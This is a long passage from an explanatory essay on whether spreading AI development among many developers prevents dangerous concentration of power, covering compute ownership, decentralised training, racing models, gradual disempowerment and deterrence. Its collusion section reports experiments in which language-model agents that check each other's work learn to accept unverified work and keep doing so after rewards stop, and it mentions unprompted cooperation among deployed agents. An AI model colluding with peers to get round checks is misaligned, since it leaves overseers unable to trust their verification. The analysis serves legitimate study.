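These comparisons all start from the date when a closed model became public. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders learned what the model behind the Hugging Face attack could do only because something went wrong. If a company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, a rival that seemed three months behind would be six months behind, and at tenfold yearly growth the gap would be 3.2-fold instead of 1.8-fold. This hidden lead matters most for the compounding argument, because a company can use its best unreleased model to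 help build the next one.

The leading closed developers are closer to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Less than three weeks later, in another issue, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's new Fable 5.2. Its eight-point lead over Google's model was as large as the average gap Epoch AI found between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. One release can evidently open a gap of that size, but so far no company has kept the others from catching up.

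Revenue could make a lead last longer. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users, and attributes the long-term gap more to economics than to ability. A company with the best model attracts more customers, whose money and feedback help it build the next one. It can also spend the money on chips, which followers can't copy. This loop is much slower than AI-run research, but it doesn't depend on the value of r.

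### Keeping a balance on purpose

Buterin has some practical experience of keeping competitors roughly equal. Ethereum runs on thousands of computers, whose owners choose between several programs, called clients, that do the same job. Independent teams write the clients so that a bug in one won't bring down the whole network, but this fails if too many people use the same client. According to *Client diversity*, a guide on Ethereum's website, a bug in a client with more than a third of the network could stop it from finalising transactions, and a bug in one with two-thirds could make the network finalise a false record.

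Buterin's *My techno-optimism* reports that the share of one Ethereum client, Prysm, fell from above 70 per cent to below 45 per cent. It attributes the fall to people in the Ethereum community, who campaigned for it and put social pressure on large operators to switch, rather than to an automatic market process. He concludes that a balance between many AI systems would be "inherently unstable", because many markets tend towards monopoly and somebody has to keep working against that tendency.

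Later history supports him. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) examines the computers that connected to one relay, a service that passes blocks of transactions to the network. During 2025, the share of blocks from operators using only Prysm fell from 28 to about 14 per cent, while the share from those using only a rival client, Lighthouse, rose from 26 to 39 per cent, or to 45 per cent excluding blocks with no data. Figures from one relay may not represent the whole network, but it seems that after people reduced one dominant client's share, another grew past the one-third mark, and readers of the study soon called for a new campaign.

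Keeping AI developers in balance would be much harder. Ethereum's clients are free and do nearly the same thing, so an operator loses little by choosing a less popular one, but a hospital or an army could lose a great deal by choosing the second-best AI. Ethereum's users can also see roughly how large each client's share is, while nobody outside a laboratory knows how good its unreleased models are. Nor do Ethereum's clients improve themselves, as AI systems might. Buterin thinks that once AI systems are more powerful than people, nothing will be able to restore the balance. If he is right, people would have to act early, while a lead still looks harmless and the leading developer can claim with some justification to have earned it.

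### Hanson's case against a single winner

Since a long debate with Yudkowsky in 2008, the economist Robin Hanson has argued that one project is very unlikely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He has suggested that the world economy might one day double every few weeks, but he expects many firms and countries to share in that growth, as they did after earlier accelerations.

Hanson argues that most innovation comes from many small improvements that people make in different places and then sell, publish or copy from one another. A project trying to take over by improving itself would have to improve faster than everyone else combined. Firms that try to make everything themselves generally lose to firms that buy what others do better. Britain got ahead in the Industrial Revolution, but other countries soon bought or copied its machines. Hanson thinks an AI project could escape this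 pattern only with an enormous, general insight that nobody else was close to finding, and he sees little in the history of technology to suggest that such insights exist.

Yudkowsky answered that human brains differ little from chimpanzee brains, yet the difference was enough to give people control of the planet. Chimpanzees could not buy or copy what made people more capable. He thought AI might make a similar jump, with one system finding improvements that its rivals could not understand in time.

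Hanson's views on competition have held up better since 2008 than his views on technology. Several companies are near the frontier, and followers have repeatedly caught up within months. But one general method, training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, has overtaken specialised programs in many fields. Hanson expected progress to depend more on accumulating many separate tools and pieces of knowledge.

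His argument is also weaker for the future than for the past, because it relies on innovators needing each other. A laboratory whose AI systems did most of its research would have less need to hire from rivals, publish, or buy other people's ideas. It could keep its discoveries on its own computers, and fewer employees would know enough to take them elsewhere. It would still need chips, electricity and customers, so it couldn't cut itself off completely.

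A project may also be able to dominate the world without outgrowing the rest of it. Britain, with between 2 and 3 per cent of the world's population, never came close to outgrowing everyone else combined, but by 1920 it controlled about a quarter of the world's land, partly because it had industrialised first. Being able to buy British machines did not give its colonies the power to end British rule. Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that one AI project will leave all the others hopelessly behind in a few days, but those reasons are much less reassuring if a project stays several months ahead and is willing to use its advantage.

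## Does spreading development also spread computing power?

Open weights let followers use the leader's software within months, but they don't give anybody more hardware. A developer that published its best model on the day it finished training would still have an advantage over most of the people who downloaded it, because it would have more chips to run the model on.

### One model, many copies

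Suppose a free model needs eight chips to run, and each copy does the work of one programmer. Someone with 800 chips can run enough copies to do the work of 100 programmers, while a company with 800,000 chips can use the same model to do the work of 100,000.

In the last section's simple model, the company would do a thousand times as much research, because it has a thousand times as much labour and compute. The real advantage is probably smaller, because copies of one model tend to produce the same ideas and would often duplicate each other's work. But the company could have many copies attempt the same problem and keep the best answer, or let each copy think for longer.

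The computing power needed to train models is even less evenly spread than the power needed to run them. A model that runs on eight chips may have taken tens of thousands to train. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026), a survey of ways to pool machines, notes that only the largest technology firms can afford pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that even publishing a powerful model's weights does not spread its capabilities on a large scale, because most people can't afford the hardware to run many copies.

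### Who has the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google holds about a quarter of the compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* attributes around three quarters of Google's share to chips Google designed itself.

The companies that own the chips often don't train the leading models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers were using in December 2025, measured in H100 equivalents.

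| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The largest of these developers had less than three times as much compute as the smallest. That is fairly encouraging for Buterin's polytheistic AI, which needs several companies of similar strength. The prospects for thousands of comparable developers are poor, since a university with a hundred H100s has less than a ten-thousandth of the compute OpenAI uses.

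The balance among the five could also change quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, and Anthropic's suppliers include Google and SpaceXAI, which compete with it. Google and Meta also use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend posts. Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If AI-run research became valuable enough, Google could move chips to it from the rest of its business, while OpenAI would have to find a supplier willing to rent it more.

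Much of the computing power is in a few very large data centers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts in November. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee is second at 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is third at 824. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Colossus 2 has the most computing power, and Epoch AI projected that it would reach the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100 chips in July. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

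Computing power is divided at least as unequally among countries as among companies. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China can supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. China could therefore keep publishing the world's best open-weight models and still be able to run far fewer copies of them than American companies.

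Owners of computing power have to keep buying more to maintain their share of the total. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over the same year, so an owner who bought nothing would have finished with less than 40 per cent of its earlier share. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, largely because newer chips are better at running them, and by that measure the owner would have kept only 22 per cent. Almost nobody can buy on the scale needed to keep up. Shilov (2026), in *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*, put Google's commitments alone at $811 billion.

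### Training over the internet

People who own a few chips each could, in principle, combine them, but the obstacle is communication between the chips. When a company trains a model in one data centre, thousands of chips each work on part of the data. After every small adjustment, they exchange results so that they all continue from the same weights. This exchange requires extremely fast cables.

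Suppose a model has ten billion weights, which take up 20 GB at two bytes each. Sending them over a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 27 minutes. If the participants had to do this after every step, sending the data for a run of 100,000 steps would take about five years.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a way round this at Google DeepMind:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
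2. Each site trains its copy alone for about 500 steps.
3. Each site works out how far its weights have moved from the starting point and shares the difference.
4. The sites average these differences and use the result to update the common model, with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds.
5. Every site takes the updated model and starts again.

Sharing once every 500 steps reduces the 1,600 seconds to about 3 seconds a step, and the five years to less than four days.

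The copies drift apart while they train alone, so it is slightly surprising that this works. Douillard and colleagues tested it with eight sites and a model with 150 million weights. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary training with the same compute and constant communication reached 15.30. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. Their largest model had just 400 million weights, but *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) found that the method kept working as models grew.

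Later projects also compress the updates they send. In Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues' *Covenant-72B* (2026), each participant sends only the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, rounds them off heavily, and saves what it left out for later updates. This shrinks an update for a 72-billion-weight model from nearly 300 GB to about 2 GB.

### How far pooled training has got

In March 2026, Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest run of its kind. The table compares it with three other pooled runs and a frontier model. The compute figures for the pooled runs use the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data.

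| Model | Weights | Tokens | Training compute | Who could contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Approved participants |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10²² FLOP | Anyone with a suitable machine |
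| Grok 4 | Not public | Not public | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | xAI only |

The Grok 4 figure comes from *Power & grid demand*, which reproduces Epoch AI's data. Covenant-72B used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, and only about 1.5 times as much as OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. At the speed assumed earlier for H100s, Colossus 2 could do all the computing for Covenant-72B in about seven minutes. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap is probably larger by now.

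Covenant-72B is a much better model than GPT-3 because methods have improved. It scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained in the ordinary way, scored 65.6. LLaMA-2-70B did better on some other tests and had nearly twice as much training data. Pooled training can therefore produce a respectable model, but Covenant-72B roughly matched one that Meta had released more than two and a half years earlier. Pooling also does not guarantee quality. Psyche Consilience, another pooled model, scored 24.2 per cent on the same exam, about what guessing would produce.

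Joining the Covenant run required hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, so in practice only small companies and rich enthusiasts could take part. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, came closer to involving ordinary people by training Pluralis-8B mostly on consumer graphics cards. They split the model between machines so that no machine had to hold all of it. Over 40 days, 330 machines took part, and they could join or leave at any time. The network got 63 per cent as much training out of each unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s would have.

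Such a network would have to be about 19,000 times as large, with more than six million machines, to do as much computing in 40 days as Grok 4 needed. As an indication of what volunteers can achieve, Kryś and colleagues cite Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins on volunteers' home computers and had about 280,000 graphics cards at its peak. A network that size would do about 4 per cent of Grok 4's computing in 40 days, if its machines were as good as those that trained Pluralis-8B. The world has enough home computers to do better, but somebody would have to persuade millions of owners to join and pay for the electricity.

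### One owner with many sites, or many owners

People use "distributed training" for two arrangements with very different political consequences. Kryś and colleagues use the term only when one organisation trains a model across several of its own sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. They call it decentralised training when many independent owners contribute machines, as happened with INTELLECT-1.

Both arrangements rely on the same techniques. Companies want these techniques because it is hard to get permission and electricity for one very large site. If a company can train across five smaller sites, a shortage of power in any one place no longer limits the size of its models. Large companies could also link distant sites through unused optical fibre across the United States. Kryś and colleagues therefore expect the leading companies to stay ahead, since they can quickly adopt any improvement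 that outsiders publish and have far more chips to use it on.

Outsiders may still gain proportionally more, because they could hardly combine their machines at all before. But a method that makes every chip useful wherever it is doesn't change who owns the chips. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that the main decentralised-training startups had raised about $145 million in total. OpenAI has committed to spending around $50 billion on compute in 2026 alone.

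People can share the work of training a model without sharing control over it. Covenant AI's team chose the data and design of Covenant-72B, and lowered the learning rate when progress slowed. In each round, a validator selected which participants' updates to use. It tested whether each update improved the model's predictions, and penalised participants whose updates helped more on random data than on their assigned data, a sign that they had copied someone else's work. These checks should catch lazy participants, but they could miss an update that improves predictions while also planting a hidden flaw. The participants exchanged their updates through storage run by a single company, Cloudflare. They did all get the finished model, because Covenant AI published the weights.

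If a network were fully decentralised, with its machines coordinating among themselves, there would be nobody a government could order to shut it down. Kryś and colleagues said that no project had yet achieved full decentralisation, though some were trying.

These techniques already make rules based on compute harder to enforce. A developer could divide a large run among several cloud providers so that each sees only a small part. The sites training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and a developer trying to avoid detection could make the exchanges less regular. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of 16 chips unmonitored. One such group would take two years to reach the treaty's banned level of training, but eight working together could reach it in about three months, or in five months if they lost as much efficiency as the Pluralis network did.

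### When training gets cheaper

Small developers gain more from waiting than from pooling computing power. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level of capability falls about a thousandfold in five years as chips and methods improve. At that rate, a project with Covenant's budget could train a model as good as Grok 4 by about 2030. The paper also cites an estimate that better methods alone would take about seven years to cut the cost that much, with a range of four to eleven.

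Kembery also describes a possible "slipstream effect", in which frontier models find training methods that make their own abilities cheaper for others to reproduce. He admits that progress could also plateau.

Falling costs affect the two main fears about AI differently. They bring forward the date when a small group could afford a model capable of helping it build a plague. But they don't stop one developer from dominating, because the leader can use the same cheaper training methods on far more chips and keep its lead over everyone else. Spreading AI could thus give many people dangerous abilities well before it gave any of them the means to restrain the leader.

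### Who profits from free models

In 2023 the researchers David Gray Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued that "open" AI can strengthen the companies it appears to challenge. Openness lets people inspect, reuse and extend a model, but large companies still control the compute, the data and much of the skilled labour. They also benefit when outside programmers build on PyTorch, which Meta created, or Google's TensorFlow, because those programmers improve the tools for free and get used to working in ways that suit the companies' own systems.

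Anthony Aguirre, whose *Keep the Future Human* (2025) warns that AI run by a few giant companies could absorb much of the economy and social life, has compared open AI with operating systems. Linux is free, anyone may alter it, and it runs most of the world's servers, yet a few cloud companies own a large share of those servers. Android, which is built on Linux, is also open, but Google's app store was not. Phone makers who wanted the store had to agree not to sell phones with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved. In 2018, the European Commission fined Google more than €4 billion for this and related conditions.

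Evidence on prices suggests that open models make AI cheaper to use. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability. Because R1's weights were public, any company with suitable chips could sell access to it too, which limited what DeepSeek or anyone else could charge. People who can't send their data to an outside company can also use open models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b runs on a single H100 chip, so a hospital can use it on its own premises.

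Much of the money still goes to the owners of the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer open-weight models on their clouds. The largest owners' share of compute rose while open models were spreading. This is weak evidence for Widder, West and Whittaker's argument, because those companies were mostly buying chips for closed models and would probably have bought them even if open models had not spread.

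Their argument is strongest for training, where outsiders with free weights must still wait for the next release. It is weaker for everyday use, because customers of an open model don't depend on its developer as customers of a closed one do. They can move to another host, or buy a few chips and leave the cloud. That freedom could matter even more if chips run short. Epoch AI expects a shortage to raise the price of the best models for people running agents, while everyone else moves to smaller, cheaper models that will soon match today's best.

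## Would many powerful AI systems keep one another in check?

People might still be in danger even if decentralisation works. Leads could stay small and computing power could spread until a hundred developers had superintelligent systems of roughly equal strength, so that nobody could dominate the rest. But a system can do enormous harm without dominating anything, and all hundred systems could neglect human interests.

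### One bad system among many

Critics of decentralisation often assume that one bad system is enough to cause a catastrophe. If each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of producing such a system each year, the yearly risk is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9 per cent, with five developers and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, with a hundred. Supporters such as LeCun expect the good systems to contain the bad one.

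A simple model can represent both views. Suppose every system has the same resources, and the good systems must spend a fixed amount to stop each dollar the bad systems spend on attacks. If the good systems can't afford this, the bad ones cause a catastrophe. The table shows the yearly chance of catastrophe, with a 1 per cent failure rate in every case.

| Cost of stopping $1 of attack | 5 developers | 100 developers |
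|---|---|---|
| $1 | 0.001% | Practically zero |
| $10 | 4.9% | Less than 0.00001% |
| $1,000 | 4.9% | 63% |

If defence takes ten times the resources of attack, one bad system can beat four good ones but not 99. Among a hundred systems, ten would have to go bad in the same year to overcome the rest. If defence takes a thousand times the resources, one bad system can beat even 99 good ones. Going from five developers to a hundred can therefore make catastrophe almost impossible or 13 times as likely, depending on how much harder defence is than attack.

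The model favours the defenders by assuming that they notice an attack in time, pool their resources and want to protect people. It also assumes that systems fail independently. If all hundred shared one flaw, there would be a 1 per cent chance that they all went bad together, leaving no defenders. That risk is much lower than 63 per cent, but still well above practically zero.

### Is attack easier than defence?

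Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey because they need several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could hardly have confiscated all the glass, and many cities would have been destroyed.

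Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

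The weakest-link calculation also applies to individuals. Even if only one person in ten million would use such a weapon, that is about 800 people worldwide. The weapon doesn't have to be very easy to make if it is destructive enough. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb. If the same effort produced a disease that could kill billions, civilisation would probably last only a few years.

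Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident that the hypothesis is false. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) points out that the danger of an invention depends partly on what people invented before it. For example, a disease that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune. This supports the d/acc idea of building defences first. But Nielsen also worries about "dominant" recipes for ruin, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people had built beforehand. The only protection might be not to develop the technology.

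Recent evidence from cybersecurity is mixed, because AI has helped both defenders and attackers. Defenders can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair protects everybody who installs it. In August 2025, at the final of a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems found 54 planted flaws in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $150 a task. That November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its model Claude to do 80 to 90 per cent of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, though only a few of the attacks succeeded.

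Defenders got a head start with Claude Mythos Preview because Anthropic was ahead of other developers and gave them early access to the model without releasing it publicly. This is a problem for supporters of decentralisation, because if Anthropic had published the weights on the first day, criminals would have started searching for software flaws at the same time as defenders.

Defence looks harder in biology. In October 2025 researchers at Microsoft and elsewhere reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign toxins so that the software DNA suppliers use to screen orders often missed them. They also helped to develop a patch, which caught about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work. The patch was quick and fairly successful, but it protects people only if suppliers screen their orders, and nobody can quickly immunise eight billion people. Nielsen mentions researchers who accidentally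 made mousepox far deadlier, and later work that made it lethal even to vaccinated mice.

An attacker can choose the field where defence is weakest. Even if AI eventually makes software very secure, an attacker could still use a biological weapon, or some weapon nobody has thought of yet.

### Racing

Competition between developers may also raise the 1 per cent. Bostrom imagines that in 1945 careful calculations had found a 1 per cent chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere and end all life, and that settling the matter would take ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might still have gone ahead for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

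*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this problem mathematically. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

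When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has a 1/n chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. The cut also raises the team's chance of causing a disaster by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so teams are less careful when they have more rivals or hate them more. If μ/(en) is greater than 1, teams choose complete safety.

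Armstrong and colleagues solved two other versions, one in which teams know only their own capability and one in which they know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when e is 1 and μ is 4, which means differences in ability matter much more than cutting corners.

| What each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% |
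| Everyone's | 23% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, and so does more knowledge, because a leader who sees a rival close behind takes risks to stay in front. But more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If e falls to 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

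The finding about knowledge is less robust than it appears in the table. Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to a race between two states. In their model, letting both sides see each other's capabilities, rather than keeping them private, increases the danger only when small leads are likely to decide the race. Otherwise it reduces the danger on balance, because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less. Einstein similarly said later that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

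If AI-run research makes small leads decisive, treaties that let governments inspect each other's projects without also limiting them could make the race worse. In both models, the winner gets a large prize. Developers who expected to keep sharing the market would have less reason to cut corners, so a balance between AI systems could reduce racing if everyone believed it would last.

### Losing influence without a takeover

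In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Andrew Critch describes how people could die out in a world with many AI systems, none of which sets out to kill them. Companies adopt software that manages staff better than managers do, and companies that refuse fall behind. Automated companies begin to trade mostly with one another. Countries that regulate them strictly lose business to countries that don't. People get cheap goods, so courts see no harm to consumers. By the time everyone realises that these companies are not working for human survival, nobody can stop them, and they eventually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

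Critch tells the story several times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks keep up. Every version ends the same way because competition drives them all. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, so it may be easier to change the whole group's mind than one member's. Fixing or shutting down a single AI system might likewise change very little.

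Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments and markets have served people partly because they needed people's work. If AI does the work more cheaply, employers no longer need workers, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI also produces more of what people read and watch, which may make it harder for them to organise. As people lose influence in one of these areas, they find it harder to keep it in the others. Aligning every system with its designer's intentions would not prevent this, and Kulveit and colleagues think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

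*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, argues that people will compete with other people who use AI before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams of people and AI win business while the AI increasingly shapes their decisions, important work could begin to drift away from human values even with people still nominally in charge.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's estimates of AI-run research, doubts that everyone would lose power if AI were aligned. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which he calls very rough notes, he accepts that people would stop earning wages, but argues that some would still own the companies and machines, and aligned AI could invest the income for them. People would also still decide which films and ideas to pay for. He can't see why the few dozen people running the leading countries and AI companies would compete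 until they lost everything, when truthful AI advisers could warn them and help them reach an agreement. He expects power to become extremely concentrated among a few people instead, and guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely.

Davidson's objection is strong, but it depends on only a few people needing to agree. In his attempt at the most plausible scenario where everyone loses power, there are about 20 frontier companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms selling customised AI. Decentralisation might therefore reduce the risk of a few people taking all the power while increasing the risk of everyone losing it.

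One proposal is to give everyone a personal AI that argues for their interests. In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit replies that companies and governments would have AI representatives too, and better ones. Someone who sues a large company today faces human lawyers, but in future their cheap model might face the best model that money can buy. A company could also design its AI systems to work together, while millions of personal AIs would serve people who want different things. Kulveit thinks personal AI would help a little, but that people also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

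Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas new technologies have usually provoked some. He expects AI to cause major social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people will act on what they expect. This is a good reason to doubt that any decline would be smooth. But opposition has often worked because employers and rulers needed the people who opposed them, so resistance would be much less effective if it came after AI had replaced most workers.

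### Would the systems check each other or collude?

For many AI systems to contain a bad one, some of them must notice what it is doing and refuse to go along. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested something similar with pairs of language-model agents that checked each other's work. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete log of what the partner had done. But each message could hold only 200 characters, and the logs ran to thousands, so an honest agent had to reject everything. The agents earned points for correct verdicts on the work, so they usually gained by accepting it.

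Pairs that never received rewards followed the rule, but many that did began to accept each other's unverified work. Cahyono saved 15 such pairs for each of three models and then changed one condition at a time.

| What changed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The agents learned that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
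| An audit message and a penalty followed each violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures are the share of rounds in which both agents broke the rule. When there were no rewards, replacing one agent with a newcomer stopped the mutual acceptance because the newcomer always refused, but the old agent usually kept accepting. When rewards continued, the newcomer often learned to accept too. When the newcomer was a different model, collusion returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs.

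The agents were not plotting against anyone, and the rule was impossible to satisfy, so this result is easy to overstate. Once Cahyono let them send complete logs, agents that had been colluding accepted the faulty work he planted in only 2 of 135 cases. The experiment suggests that AI systems will check each other if they have the means and a reason, but that a bad habit can continue after the incentive that created it is gone.

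Nobody told Cahyono's agents to collude. *Colosseum* (2026), a framework for auditing groups of agents, defines unprompted collusion as behaviour that favours a coalition when the agents' instructions give no weight to the coalition's interests. The OpenAI agents that found one another in July 2026 also cooperated without being told to, on a much larger scale. Agents can behave like this without sharing a secret goal, as long as each can score better by cooperating with the others.

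Diversity should help, because systems with different designs and training are less likely to fail in the same way at once. Gradient Institute's *scaling sameness* warns that when identical agents share a weakness, they may all confidently reach the same wrong answer. To a human supervisor, this looks like agreement between independent checks. Ethereum's developers maintain several different clients for much the same reason.

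Having many owners doesn't guarantee this diversity. If a million people run the same open-weight model, they all have a system with the same flaws, and models trained on a leading model's outputs may inherit some of its flaws. Even separately developed models make similar mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one large set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made the models, so there may be far fewer independent defenders than developers.

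### Deterrence by sabotage

Governments might try to keep AI projects in balance by threatening to disable any that could pull far ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It argues that a country can't tolerate a rival's bid for superintelligence, because the rival could either lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and be able to dominate everyone else. Each country would therefore disable such a project, and because all of them know this, none would start one.

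Barnett and Scher list threatened attacks of increasing severity: cyberattacks, corrupting a model during training, and destroying data centres or the factories that supply their chips. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear programme, and the United States used cyberattacks against North Korea's. The second is a less encouraging precedent, because North Korea still built a bomb.

Barnett and Scher point out that deterrence would be stable only if each side could see what the other was doing and had the means to stop it. Both conditions could fail, because outsiders often don't know how good a company's unreleased models are, and a project split among many sites has no single building to attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises the possibility that projects will become very resistant to hacking and other covert sabotage. Countries could then rely only on the threat of missile strikes,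 which Hendrycks and his co-authors regard as a last resort. The paper describes that situation as dangerously unstable.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is also misleading in one respect, because MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable to attack. According to Bostrom, nuclear strategists widely credit the stability of the later Cold War to weapons that could survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, which left neither side much to gain by striking first. Under MAIM, every government would still have a reason to protect its own AI projects, and a government that expected its rival's data centres to be out of reach within a year would have a reason to attack them now.

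It might also attack by mistake. Critch describes two countries that each set up automatic retaliation to deter the other. A faulty detector then starts a war that kills everyone. A missile launch is a distinct event, but a training run for a superintelligence may look much like one for an ordinary model until it is nearly finished.

MAIM could still delay superintelligent AI. A country that fears sabotage may decide that negotiating is safer than racing, and the threat doesn't require rivals to trust each other. But only a few governments could find and disable a frontier project, so everyone else would depend on their judgement about which projects to allow.

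## Does governance itself concentrate power?

Every way of holding AI back requires somebody to decide which projects may continue. People who favour decentralisation object that an authority strong enough to stop superintelligence everywhere might also be impossible to remove. Past tyrannies ended when the ruler died, foreign armies won, or people stopped obeying. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) points out that AI systems could keep pursuing a dictator's aims after his death, and that a single world regime would have no foreign enemies. AI could also make disobedience much less effective.

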